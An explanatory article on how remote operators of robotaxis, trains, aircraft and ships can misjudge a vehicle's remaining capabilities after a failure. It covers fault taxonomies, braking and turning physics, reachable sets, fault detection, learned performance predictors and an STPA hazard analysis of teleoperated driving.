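# Remote operators' mistaken beliefs about what a vehicle can still do after a failure

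## Remote supervision and what counts as a failure

Remote supervision is the practice of overseeing a vehicle from outside it, over a radio or data link. A remote operator may watch the vehicle, send it guidance or drive it. Railways, air forces, shipowners and robotaxi firms employ remote operators, usually because the software on board can handle ordinary travel but not other situations, such as breakdowns. A vehicle with a failed steering motor or a weak brake can often still move, but it can no longer do everything it could before. The operator who decides where it goes next has to judge what it can still do from a desk that may be on another continent.

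### Watching, advising and driving

Much of the careful vocabulary for remote supervision comes from road traffic. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by where the operator's input enters the driving software. The software senses the surroundings, plans a movement, and then acts through the steering, throttle and brakes. An operator whose input enters at the sensing or planning stage is assisting, and the software still drives. If the input goes straight to the acting stage, the operator is driving. The type of controls the operator uses doesn't decide the category. An operator might turn a steering wheel to show that a car should go around a dark patch on the road, and the software could use that movement only to decide whether the patch is an object or a shadow. Remote monitoring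 means observing the vehicle's data without influencing its motion. Shi and colleagues treat it as part of both assistance and driving, though other writers list it as a third job.

Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies in February 2026 what their remote staff may do, and most described assistance only. At Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, specialists give information or advice, and the truck's own system acts on it only when it can do so safely (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Zoox, a robotaxi company, wrote that its staff also monitor the fleet. Tesla reported the most operator control, writing that its operators may change a robotaxi's path and, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is stationary or nearly so and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has no remote drivers, but its reply mentions a tool, so far used only in training,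 with which an operator could prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. It is not obvious whether this counts as assistance or driving.

All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Edward J. Markey's office doubts this in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, citing a Waymo car that relied on wrong information from an operator and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. An operator's mistaken belief can therefore matter even when the operator never steers the vehicle.

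Waymo had about 70 assistance staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or roughly one person for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). This ratio is possible because nobody watches a given car continuously. An operator answers one request and returns to a pool, so they start each request without having seen how the car was handling ten minutes earlier. By late November the fleet had reached 4,488 cars, all of which were recalled, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The cars were providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets, but freeway trips had stopped. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that California had barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, and that Waymo had then paused driverless freeway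 rides nationwide.

Remote supervision is older on railways. Driverless metros have run since the 1980s, and Rio Tinto's iron-ore trains cross the Pilbara region of Western Australia with nobody aboard, supervised by controllers in Perth some 1,500 kilometres away. In the air, the counterpart of remote driving is the MQ-9 Reaper, a military aircraft that a pilot in a ground station controls over a satellite link for most of a mission, although an autopilot does much of the flying. Remote operation is less advanced on large ships. The *Yara Birkeland*, a Norwegian electric container ship designed to sail under supervision from shore, entered service in 2022 with a crew still aboard, while small survey boats already work without one.

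### The control loop

Whatever the vehicle, the same loop connects it to the operator:

sensors → link → display → operator → command → link → vehicle controller → actuators → motion → sensors

Sensors measure the surroundings and, to some extent, the vehicle itself. Software compresses the data for the link, and software at the other end unpacks it and displays a selection. The operator looks at the display, decides what to do, and enters a trajectory command, meaning any input that fixes where the vehicle will go and how fast. This may be a steering angle, a drawn path or a click that approves a manoeuvre. The vehicle's controller turns the command into instructions for the actuators (the motors and brakes that produce the movement), and the sensors measure the result. Software can alter the command along the way. Shi and colleagues describe how a program at the operator's desk may join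 separate waypoints into a path, and one on the vehicle may block a steering input that would lead to a collision.

Waymo reports a median one-way delay between vehicle and remote operator of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 50 km/h, a car travels roughly two metres in 150 milliseconds and three and a half in 250. The delay can also differ by direction. Motional, another robotaxi company, reported delays of 300 milliseconds from vehicle to operator and 80 milliseconds back to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, so the operator's picture is older than the command delay would suggest.

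When a component breaks, delay is probably a smaller problem than missing information. A driver in the seat may feel the car pull to one side or the brake pedal go soft. A remote operator has to infer the same fault from how the vehicle moves, unless a sensor detects it, the software passes it on, and the display shows it in a form the operator can understand.

### Fault, degradation and failure

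Engineers distinguish between a fault and a failure. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) takes both terms from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail. A failure is the end of the component's intended behaviour because of a fault. A crack in a brake hose is a fault, and it may not cause a failure for months. The failure occurs when the hose bursts and the circuit loses pressure. Degradation lies between the two, as when the hose leaks and the brake still works, but less strongly.

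A system's behavior after something goes wrong depends on *f*, the combination of faults present. Stolte and colleagues sort the outcomes with two quantities. Operability, *o(f)*, is 1 if the system does its job without posing an unreasonable risk, 0 if it has stopped doing its job but still poses no unreasonable risk, and −1 if it poses an unreasonable risk. Available performance, *p<sub>a</sub>(f)*, is how well the system can still do its job. They compare it with nominal performance, *p<sub>nom</sub>*, the performance they expect of a fault-free system.

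| Behaviour | What the system does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Carries on safely, at full nominal performance | *o(f)* = 1 and *p<sub>a</sub>(f)* ≥ *p<sub>nom</sub>* |
| Fail-degraded | Carries on safely, below nominal performance | *o(f)* = 1 and *p<sub>a</sub>(f)* < *p<sub>nom</sub>* |
| Fail-safe | Stops its normal function and goes to a defined, safe condition | *o(f)* = 0 |
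| Fail-unsafe | Cannot stay safe | *o(f)* = −1 |

Their worked example is a steering system without a mechanical column, in which two electric motors, A and B, push the steering rack. Suppose that steering requires 10 units of torque (the numbers are illustrative) and that motor A develops a fault and switches itself off. If motor B alone can supply 10 units, the steering is fail-operational. If motor B can supply only 6, the steering is fail-degraded, provided that 6 units are enough to drive safely. The car still turns, but perhaps not as sharply or as quickly as before. Motor A itself was fail-safe in both cases, because it stopped producing torque when it failed.

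The same event thus has different names at different levels, and the lowest-level name is of little use to an operator. "Steering motor A failed" is true of both cars, but an operator can't work out from it which turns either car can still make. The operator needs to know the vehicle's remaining manoeuvrability, which is the set of motions it can still carry out within safe limits in its present condition. Stolte and colleagues, writing about hardware and software, note that the systems around a fail-operational system can go on as before, while the layers above a fail-degraded system may have to adapt. This also applies to remote supervision, where the operator is one of those layers.

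### Stopping, and starting again

Road vehicles usually respond to serious trouble by stopping. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the engineering standard SAE J3016, which defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to this condition is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. A car stopped in a live lane may meet the definition even though the remaining risk is unacceptable. In earlier simulations, several of the same researchers judged that, under their assumptions, braking in a straight line after losing the connection on an urban road was unsafe because of the vehicle behind.

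Brettin and colleagues also argue that losing the link, or having it fall below a usable quality, counts as a failure in itself, because a remote driver can then no longer control the vehicle. In their example, an operator is guiding a car through a construction site that its software cannot handle when the connection degrades. The software is now outside the conditions it was designed for, the operator cannot steer, and neither may be able to bring the car to a sensible stop.

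Somebody also has to decide when the stopped vehicle may move again. In *Technical report of the working group “Research Needs in Teleoperation”* (2023), a German expert group (Baumann, Bengler and colleagues) assigned that decision differently for the two kinds of remote work. Under remote assistance, the operator may propose a manoeuvre, but the vehicle's system must validate it and makes the final decision on leaving the minimal risk condition. Under event-based remote driving, where the operator takes over for part of a trip, the remote driver makes the final decision. If the car stopped because a component failed, the driver's idea of what it can still do matters most at that moment. Aircraft have no equivalent of pulling over, and a ship that stops its engines will drift, so their operators may have to go on commanding a damaged vehicle whether or not they understand it.

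### One failure at a time

Safety engineers often assume that only one fault will be present at once, and Stolte and colleagues note that the car industry regularly works this way. This is partly because there are too many combinations of faults to examine. A system with 100 possible faults has 4,950 pairs of faults and about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations in all. A single combination that the designers did not cover is enough to make a claim about the whole system false, so calling a vehicle "fail-operational" is shorthand for saying that it is fail-operational for the faults its designers considered.

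The other reason is probability. If each of the two steering motors has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any given hour, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, which a designer may reasonably ignore. Independence is a large assumption, since one flooded compartment or software error can disable both motors. Under that assumption, once motor A has failed, the chance of losing steering within the next hour is 1 in 100,000. This is 100,000 times higher than before, although the car drives exactly as it did if motor B is strong enough.

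The definition of fail-operational does not account for this loss, because it compares what the system can do with what the job requires, and the job did not require the spare motor. An operator who sees the car steering normally may conclude that it is healthy, when it can still take the next corner but has lost its backup. Whether this mistake matters depends on what the operator has the car do next. A slow trip to the nearest lay-by carries little risk, but an hour on a fast road carries rather more.

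### The operator's picture of the vehicle

Psychologists and engineers use the term mental model for the operator's understanding of the vehicle's present state and how it will respond to commands. Mental models are a formal part of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and that researchers have since applied to teleoperated road vehicles. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, and analysts use it to look for commands that are hazardous in their context even when every remaining part works as designed. It recognises four kinds of these unsafe control actions. If a robotaxi has lost half its braking force, for example, the operator may give a command that is now dangerous, such as approving a route down a steep ramp. The operator may also fail to give a necessary command, letting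 the car drive on when it should stop. A command may be mistimed, as when the operator orders a stop at the usual distance from a junction but the car now needs twice that distance. Or it may last for the wrong length of time, as when a remote driver brakes only for as long as would have been enough before the failure. The analyst then asks why a competent operator would make such an error. A common reason is that the command would have been appropriate if the vehicle had been in the state the operator believed it was in.

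The operator's picture of the vehicle can be wrong in either direction. It may still describe the healthy vehicle, or it may describe one more damaged than it is. In the second case, an operator who believes a stalled car cannot move at all may leave it across a railway line when it could have crept clear, and a pilot who thinks an aircraft is more damaged than it is may land in a field when a runway is still within reach. What happens when operators make either mistake?

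## How a single failure changes what a vehicle can do

An operator's picture of a damaged vehicle is right only if it matches what the vehicle can still do, and for simple manoeuvres basic physics gives a fair estimate of that. A car that brakes steadily from speed *v* with deceleration *a* travels this distance before it stops:

*v*² / (2*a*)

From 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 12 metres. If a failure halves its braking to 4 m/s², it needs about 24 metres and is still travelling at 35 km/h at the 12-metre mark. To stop within 12 metres, the damaged car would have to start braking from no more than 35 km/h. These distances exclude how far the car travels before the brakes begin to act, including during any delay on the link.

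At low speed, the radius of the tightest turn depends on the wheelbase *L*, the distance between the front and rear axles, and on the largest angle *δ* to which the front wheels can steer:

*L* / tan *δ*

A car with a wheelbase of 2.9 metres and a steering limit of 30° has a turning radius of about 5 metres, so it can turn round in a wide street. If a failure reduces the steering limit to 10°, the radius grows to about 16 metres, and the car needs a space the size of a car park to do so.

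On a fast road the same car would probably seem to steer normally. At 50 km/h, tyre grip and passenger comfort limit how sharply it can turn long before the steering does. If sideways acceleration is limited to 4 m/s², the tightest curve the car can take at that speed has a radius of 48 metres and needs less than 4° of steering. The missing 20° would make no difference until the car reached a tight corner or a depot gate.

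### The reachable set

Engineers describe such changes in general terms using the reachable set, which contains every position, heading and speed that a vehicle could have after a given time. Suppose the vehicle's state *x* (its position, speed and so on) changes according to *dx/dt* = *f*(*x*, *u*), where *u* is the actuator inputs and *U* is the set of inputs the actuators can deliver. The reachable set after time *T* contains every state *x*(*T*) that inputs from *U* can produce. A failure may reduce *U*, as weak brakes do. It may also change *f*, as a burst tyre does, because the same steering angle then produces a different motion.

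Stolte (2021), in *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control*, surveyed 172 publications on road vehicles and found that many describe a damaged actuator with one equation:

*u<sub>f</sub>* = *εu* + *u*<sub>+</sub>

Here *u* is the intended input, *u<sub>f</sub>* is what the actuator delivers, *ε* is a factor between 0 and 1, and *u*<sub>+</sub> is an unwanted addition. A brake at half strength has *ε* = 0.5 and *u*<sub>+</sub> = 0. The car can still do the same kinds of things, only less forcefully. Steering stuck at 5° has *ε* = 0 and *u*<sub>+</sub> = 5°, and it makes some motions impossible. If both front wheels of the example car stick at that angle, the car can only follow a circle with a radius of 33 metres. It can stop anywhere on the circle, but it can't drive straight ahead, which an operator would probably assume it could still do.

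A failure can limit a vehicle more in one direction than the other. A car whose wheels steer 30° to the left but only 10° to the right can turn into a side street on its left but not into a matching one on its right. The effects of a failure can also appear later. A dragging brake may work normally at the top of a long hill and overheat on the way down, so the vehicle may be able to do less halfway along a route than it could when the operator approved it.

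### Aircraft, trains and ships

An aircraft that loses its only engine can still glide. In still air it covers a distance equal to its height multiplied by its glide ratio, so an aircraft with a ratio of 15 covers 22.5 km from a height of 1,500 metres (the numbers here and for drones, trains and ships are illustrative). Flying into a headwind of a third of its airspeed, it covers only 15 km. A battery-powered drone's range depends on its remaining charge and the wind. With ten minutes of charge and an airspeed of 15 m/s, it can fly 9 km in still air. In a wind of 10 m/s, it can fly 15 km downwind but only 3 km upwind. Rotor damage may also shorten the ten minutes, since the motors may need more power to keep the drone up.

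Damage can also change the range of speeds at which an aircraft can fly. Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues, in *On-Line Safe Flight Envelope Determination for Impaired Aircraft*, calculated this for a computer model of a 120-tonne, twin-engined airliner with its flaps and landing gear down. In a banked turn, only part of the wing's lift holds the aircraft up. The steepest bank at which it can stay level is therefore the angle *φ* for which cos *φ* equals the weight divided by the greatest lift that the wing can produce. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so ice that removes 20% of it has very different effects at different speeds:

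| Airspeed | Steepest level bank without ice | With ice |
|---|---|---|
| 84 m/s | 66° | 60° |
| 75 m/s | 60° | 50° |
| 66 m/s | 49° | 35° |
| 59 m/s | 35° | about 0° |
| 53 m/s | about 0° | cannot stay level |

At 84 m/s the iced aircraft can bank 6° less than before, but a pilot would hardly need those 6° because airliners rarely bank beyond 35°. At 59 m/s it can no longer turn without descending or stalling. If the ice also makes the wing stall at 8° to the airflow instead of 14.5°, the aircraft cannot hold steady flight below about 70 m/s.

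A fault in the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that balances the nose, can lower an aircraft's top speed. When Lombaerts and colleagues modelled a stabiliser 8° out of position, the elevators (the movable flaps behind it) reached the limit of their travel correcting for it, and the top speed in level flight fell from 135 to 100 m/s. Slowing down is a sensible response to this fault and to weak brakes on a car, but it brings an iced aircraft closer to a stall. These are calculations for airliners with a crew on board, though the physics is the same for an aircraft with a pilot on the ground.

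The effect of a brake failure on a train's stopping distance depends heavily on the gradient. Railways rate the strength of each vehicle's brakes as a "braked weight" and compare the total with the weight of the whole train. If a train travelling at 80 km/h can brake at 0.6 m/s² on level track, losing a third of its braked weight would reduce its braking to 0.4 m/s². Its stopping distance would rise by half, from about 410 to 620 metres. On a 2% descent, gravity cancels about 0.2 m/s² of the braking in both cases, so the same failure would double the stopping distance from about 610 to 1,210 metres. On a descent slightly steeper than 4%, the damaged train could not stop.

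A ship has to overcome wind and current. The force of the wind grows with the square of its speed, so a 10 m/s wind pushes a ship with 1,000 square metres of exposed side sideways with roughly 60 kilonewtons, and a 15 m/s wind with roughly 140. Two side thrusters of 100 kilonewtons each can hold the ship in position in either wind, but if one fails, the other can hold it only in the lighter wind. Similarly, a ship that moves through the water at 4 knots can advance against a 3-knot current, but if a failure cuts its speed to 2 knots, the current carries it backwards while its propeller is still turning ahead.

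### What the other actuators can cover

Some vehicles have more actuators than they need, so if one fails, software can redistribute its work to the healthy ones. This is called fault-tolerant control. Stolte, Liao and colleagues tested how far it can compensate for a failure in *Investigating Functional Redundancies in the Context of Vehicle Automation* (2018). They simulated a 2.2-tonne car in which each wheel has its own motor, brake and steering. The car had to swerve at about 14 m/s (50 km/h), hard enough to bring the tyres close to the limit of their grip.

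Their controller uses model predictive control. Every 50 milliseconds it calculates how the car would move over the next second under different sequences of inputs, picks the sequence that keeps the car closest to the planned path, and applies the first input in it. After a fault, the researchers changed the controller's model of the car to match the damage. They assumed that the car takes 0.2 seconds to diagnose the fault and travels 2.8 metres in that time, with the controller still using the model of the undamaged car. They treated a sideways error of more than 0.3 metres or a heading error of more than 10° as unsafe.

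| Fault | Largest sideways error | Largest heading error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 m | 2° |
| No torque at the rear right wheel | 0.05 m | 2° |
| Constant unwanted torque at the rear left wheel | 0.05 m | 2° |
| Front right steering limited to 3° either way | 0.23 m | 6° |
| Front right steering stuck straight ahead | 0.74 m | 7° |
| Front right brake needlessly in anti-lock mode | 0.33 m | 16° |
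| One front wheel stuck at 5° | 1.41 m | 22° |
| Front right wheel locked | 2.26 m | 28° |
| Front right steering stuck at 30° | 4.99 m | 44° |

Losing the drive and brakes at one wheel made practically no difference. Neither did a motor that kept driving its wheel when it shouldn't have, because the controller applied an opposite torque to the other wheel on the same side. A locked wheel was far worse because it slides instead of rolling. Sliding uses up the tyre's grip, so the wheel drags the car to one side and can't help steer it. The effect of stuck steering depended on which wheel was stuck and which way it pointed.

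Stolte and colleagues conclude that a failing brake or motor should produce little or no torque, since the other wheels can compensate, but that each steering actuator must keep working after a fault. They tested a single swerve without sensor noise, so the table is better evidence for how the faults rank than for the exact distances. An ordinary car also has fewer spare actuators than their test vehicle, because its front wheels steer together and its rear wheels usually don't steer.

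Research has concentrated on the faults that are easier to compensate for. In the 2021 survey, Stolte counted 66 publications on wheels that receive no torque, 54 on reduced torque, and only six on wheels that lock or spin. Successful compensation can hide a fault from the operator.

### Detecting a fault and measuring it

Software needs a diagnosis before it can compensate for a fault or calculate new limits. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2023) divides diagnosis into three steps. Detection establishes that there is a fault, isolation finds where it is, and identification determines its type and size.

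A common way to detect a fault is to compare the vehicle's measured motion with the motion that a model of the healthy vehicle predicts. If the example car drives at 5 m/s with its wheels commanded to 10°, its heading should change by about 17° per second. If the sensors measure 9° per second, something is wrong, but the cause might be a weak steering motor, ice on the road or a faulty motion sensor. To isolate the fault, the software needs other evidence, such as a direct measurement of the wheel angle. To identify it, the software has to work out whether the wheels have stopped at a limit or are turning too slowly.

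This method can miss a fault that limits how far the wheels can turn. A car that cannot steer beyond 10° moves exactly as the model predicts until a manoeuvre requires a larger angle. Unless the steering motor has a sensor that reports the fault directly, or the car tests its full steering range while parked, the first sign of the fault may come in the middle of that manoeuvre.

Machine learning has made diagnosis more precise. *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction* (Sarker, Dabaghian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers broke the tips off the blades of a real six-rotor drone and trained a neural network to recognise the damage in flight. The network receives one second of data at a time on the drone's position, attitude and motion and the speed of each rotor. It identified the damaged rotor more than 99% of the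 time, and about 96% of its damage estimates were within one percentage point of the true value.

Earlier detectors often did worse outside a simulator. Sarker and colleagues review one that located the faulty rotor in over 99% of simulated cases but in only 76.3% of real indoor flights. Another had difficulty detecting a rotor that had lost less than 6% of its effectiveness. The new result is stronger because it comes from real flights, although it covers one drone and one kind of damage. Even with a perfect estimate of the damage to a blade, an operator would not know how much wind the drone can now withstand.

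van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, look for lost stability without identifying a fault at all. As a controlled system approaches instability, it usually takes longer to recover from small disturbances, and each measurement comes to resemble the one before it more closely. A statistic called the lag-1 autocorrelation captures this resemblance and approaches 1 near the point of instability.

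Van Beers and colleagues first demonstrated the method on a simulated pole balancing on a cart, increasing in steps the pull that topples the pole. Between half and twice the normal pull, the pole's average error stayed below 0.2°, so the controller seemed to be doing equally well throughout, but the autocorrelation rose from 0.73 to 0.79. At three times the normal pull, the pole fell in 98 of 100 runs. They found the same warning pattern in a real four-rotor drone as they progressively damaged its propellers. They do not expect the method to work for sudden, severe failures, because the system then skips the stage in which it would slow down.

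### From the fault to the new limits

Once software has a model of the damaged vehicle, it can calculate the reachable set. The method of Lombaerts and colleagues uses the aircraft's motion sensors to estimate how much lift and drag the wings now produce. It then searches a grid of speeds and climb angles for "trim" states, in which the forces balance and the aircraft can fly steadily. On a laptop, searching 5,029 grid points took 21 milliseconds, fast enough to repeat as the damage changes.

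An aircraft can do more than fly steadily, so the last step adds the motions into and out of steady flight. Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues define two sets of states in *Safe maneuvering envelope estimation based on a physical approach*. The forward reachable set contains the states the aircraft can reach from steady flight, and the backward reachable set contains those from which it can return to steady flight. The safe envelope is the overlap of the two sets. They call the backward set the "survivable" envelope, because an aircraft pushed out of the safe envelope by a gust can still recover if it stays within the backward set.

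States in the forward set but outside the backward set are the most relevant to trajectory commands, because the vehicle can enter them but cannot get back in the time allowed (five seconds in the airliner calculations). Similarly, a car with weak brakes can drive onto a steep ramp but may not be able to stop on it. Brettin and colleagues do not calculate reachable sets, but they propose a related rule that a remotely driven car should operate only where it can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

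Because the estimates of the impaired airliner's lift and drag are uncertain, the calculation counts a state as recoverable only if the aircraft can get back to steady flight for every value within the uncertain range. If the damage is milder than the worst case, the calculated envelope of recoverable states is smaller than the true one.

The main obstacle to calculating what a damaged vehicle can still reach is the amount of computation. With 50 grid points for each quantity, a vehicle described by three quantities needs 125,000 points, but one described by ten needs nearly 10<sup>17</sup>. Lombaerts and colleagues reduce the computation by separating fast motions from slow ones, which turns one problem with nine quantities into three problems with three each. Other researchers start from a set calculated in advance for the healthy vehicle. *Online Guaranteed Reachable Set Approximation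 for Systems with Changed Dynamics* (2022) describes how to shrink or inflate that set by a bound on how far the damaged vehicle can stray from the healthy one's motion. Shrinking it gives an inner set that the damaged vehicle can certainly reach, and inflating it gives an outer set that the vehicle certainly cannot leave. A planner should use the inner set to check whether a car can get to a lay-by and the outer set to check whether it could hit a barrier.

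A vehicle can also estimate the set of states it can reach while it is driving. In *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025), researchers put a 2 kg load on a small racing robot. The sets from their continually updated model still contained the robot's motion, while those from an ordinary least-squares model did not. The sets were large at first, when the model had little data, so a vehicle using this method would have to drive cautiously just after a change.

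Some planners account for failures before they happen. *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures* (2026) gives each possible actuator failure its own backward reachable set, which the planner uses to check whether the robot could still get from one point on its path to the next if that failure occurred. Using this method on a road would require listing the possible failures in advance. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, says that backup paths must also work even when fault indicators are noisy.

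### Learned predictors

Describing the motion of a car with separate actuators at every wheel takes about ten quantities, which is too many for most reachability methods to handle while the car is driving. In *Conformal Prediction of Motion Control Performance for an Automated Vehicle*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to predict only how far a damaged car would stray sideways from its planned path if it attempted a particular lane change.

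Researchers simulated 20,000 lane changes by MOBILE, a research car at the Technical University of Braunschweig with four independently steered wheels. The runs combined 50 stretches of a real ring road, 20 variants of the manoeuvre and 20 conditions of the car, one of them fault-free. The researchers trained a neural network to predict a range for the largest sideways error. They then used 2,000 runs held out of training to calibrate the ranges, adjusting their width so that they should contain the true error in a chosen share of cases, such as 95% or 99%. This technique, conformal prediction, works even with an inaccurate network, but the ranges are then wide. The chosen share is guaranteed only on average, and only for cases that resemble the calibration runs. On the test runs, the ranges contained the true error 93.7% of the time for the 95% target and 99.1% for the 99% target.

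In their worked example, MOBILE is travelling at 50 km/h when it finds a stopped vehicle in its lane, and it must either change lanes or stop. The lane is 2.78 metres wide at its narrowest and the car 1.96, which leaves 0.41 metres on each side. Schubert and colleagues compared the upper end of the predicted range with the true error for six steering conditions and five acceleration limits, 30 cases in all. The true error exceeded the 95% bound in three of them:

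| Steering condition | Acceleration limit | 95% bound | 99% bound | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front right wheel almost unable to steer | 1 m/s² | 0.03 m | 0.12 m | 0.10 m |
| Front right wheel almost unable to steer | 2 m/s² | 0.12 m | 0.27 m | 0.19 m |
| Three wheels with restricted steering | 2 m/s² | 0.26 m | 0.18 m | 0.27 m |

None of these misses would have taken the car out of its lane, because the true errors were all well below 0.41 metres. If the car had only 0.15 metres to spare, however, the second miss would have led it to attempt a lane change that it could not complete safely. All three misses occurred in gentle manoeuvres, which a careful planner or operator would probably choose for a damaged car. In the third case, the 99% bound was lower than the 95% bound, and so further from the true error. This can happen because the researchers trained a separate network for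 each target. A higher percentage makes the ranges wider on average, but not necessarily in every case.

Thirty cases are too few to measure an error rate, but they do show which lane changes the predictor would have approved. With the 95% bound and the 0.41-metre limit, it would have approved 23, all of them feasible, and refused seven, only two of which were infeasible. For the car with the nearly fixed front wheel and a limit of 3 m/s², the stricter 99% bound gave 0.53 metres and would have ruled out a lane change whose true error was 0.19 metres. Every unnecessary refusal leaves the car standing in its lane, which also has risks.

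The predictor also represents one-sided damage poorly. It describes each actuator by a single number, the larger of its two remaining limits as a share of the healthy limit. If a healthy wheel can turn 30° each way, a damaged wheel that can turn 30° left but only 10° right still scores 100%, the same as a healthy one. Schubert and colleagues write that this simplification overestimates the effect of one-sided damage, but the formula as printed underestimates it.

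*Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (Reuter, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 33,300 simulated runs that included following a lane as well as changing it. With a 90% target, the original calibration method covered 90.8% of all test cases, but 94.3% on straighter lanes and only 84.8% on curvier ones. Calibrating the two groups separately brought coverage to 90.5% and 90.8% respectively. However, someone still has to choose the groups, and a good average could still hide low coverage in a group that nobody thought to separate, such as cars with one particular kind of damage.

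A moderate loss of steering may matter little, as the paper's example shows. In one condition, the wheels could steer to only 36–70% of their normal angles. During a lane change at the highest acceleration limit, the car strayed 0.28 metres from its path, compared with 0.27 metres for a healthy car. In a more severe condition, two wheels could steer to no more than 15% of their normal angles. The car still managed the lane change at a limit of 4 m/s², with an error of 0.35 metres, but at 4.5 m/s² the error rose to at least 0.68 metres. The predictor accepted the manoeuvre at 4 m/s² and rejected it at 4.5 m/s².

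These studies come from one institute and simulate the same car, and Reuter and colleagues say tests on real roads must come next. Both predictors also need fault-detection software to report how far each wheel can still steer. If the software reports that a wheel has 70% of its steering left when it has only 15%, the predictor will return a narrow range for a car in much better condition than the real one.

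## How operators come to misjudge a failed vehicle

Remote operators get most of what they know about a vehicle's condition from its software, which may have missed the fault or measured it badly. Even when the software's diagnosis is right, the operator can misunderstand the vehicle's condition. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from a hazard analysis of remote driving, from airline cockpits, and from experiments with small robots in good working order, so applying it to a failed vehicle requires some inference.

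### Four kinds of mistake

| Mistake | What the operator believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimating the vehicle | The car brakes normally | It brakes at half strength |
| Underestimating it | The car cannot turn left | It can turn left, but only gently |
| Misplacing the loss | The steering pulls to the right | The front left brake has failed |
| Missing that the loss grows | The brakes are slightly weak | They are slightly weak at 20 km/h and dangerously weak at 80 km/h |

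Operators tend to discover that they have overestimated a vehicle when it fails to do what they wanted, but underestimates can last much longer. An operator who thinks a car can't turn left will send it another way and so never find out that it could have turned.

An operator who blames the wrong part for a failure usually misjudges two parts. For example, when the front left brake fails, the car pulls to the right whenever it brakes, because the right-hand brake provides most of the braking force. An operator who blames the steering underestimates what the steering can still do and overestimates what the brakes can do.

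Operators can easily miss a loss that grows with speed if they test the vehicle cautiously at low speed. If a failure halves a car's braking from 8 to 4 m/s², it adds about 2 metres to the stopping distance at 20 km/h but 31 metres at 80 km/h. Losses can also grow with time. An operator who tries the brakes just after a hose starts to leak may judge them correctly then but overestimate them twenty minutes later.

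### A hazard analysis of remote driving

In *Systems-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Teleoperated Road Vehicles*, Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2021) applied STPA to a car that an operator drives over a mobile network with a steering wheel and pedals. They started from two losses, injury to people and damage to the car or other objects, and named four hazards that could lead to them: the car comes too close to something, leaves its lane, breaks a traffic law or exceeds its safe operating envelope.

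The researchers looked for unsafe commands by combining five conditions: whether the car is moving, where other road users are, whether the road is slippery, whether there is a sign or signal to obey, and whether the curve of the lane is changing. They listed 17 unsafe control actions for the brake pedal alone. For example, the operator might brake too late for an obstacle, or so hard that the vehicle behind hits the car.

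Hoffmann and Diermeyer then looked for everything that could cause one of the 17, in which the operator does not brake although something is in the lane ahead. They found 27 causal factors (CF-1 to CF-27). Many are in the equipment, such as dirt on a lens, lost data or a frozen screen. Others are in the operator's mental model, which may have wrong or missing information about the objects around the car (CF-1), the car's own motion or size (CF-2), or how the vehicle, its actuators or the interface behave (CF-3).

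Not knowing that the brakes are weak is a clear case of CF-3, even if the operator sees the obstacle and reads the speed correctly.

CF-6 describes how an operator's correct mental model can become wrong if they don't update it when the vehicle they control changes. Hoffmann and Diermeyer give the example of an operator who switches to a different vehicle. A failure has much the same effect, except that the operator may not know anything has changed.

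CF-21 concerns the display. The system's interface can predict the car's path from the measured steering angle and a model of how the car moves. If the model contains the wrong values for the vehicle or the road's grip, the predicted path is wrong, and an object the car will hit can appear to be safely outside it.

Suppose an operator's display shows a car turning with a radius of 16 metres, but a damaged front tyre widens the turn to 20 metres. After 10 metres, the car is about 60 centimetres outside the line on the screen. An operator who uses that line to steer past a parked van may scrape the van, and steering more carefully wouldn't help because the line itself is wrong.

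Hoffmann and Diermeyer were looking for problems that belong to remote driving in general, not studying broken vehicles. They deliberately represented the vehicle only by its motion, and none of their five conditions describes the state of the car. A broken brake would normally appear in the part of STPA that covers why a vehicle might fail to carry out a good command, but they published only the causes of bad commands. Their conditions make 64 combinations, and adding a sixth for normal or weak brakes would double that to 128. The analysis is therefore good evidence that these mistakes are possible, but not of how often operators make them.

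### Faults that never reach the operator

The simplest reason operators misjudge a failed vehicle is that nobody tells them about the fault. The vehicle's software may not have detected it, for example if the fault limits the steering but no recent manoeuvre has reached that limit. Such faults can go undetected partly because carmakers have long been able to rely on a driver to notice them.

ISO 26262 rates a hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily a driver could prevent it, which engineers call controllability. When the first two ratings are at their worst, a part must meet the highest of four safety levels if fewer than 90% of drivers could keep control, but only the second-lowest if at least 99% could.

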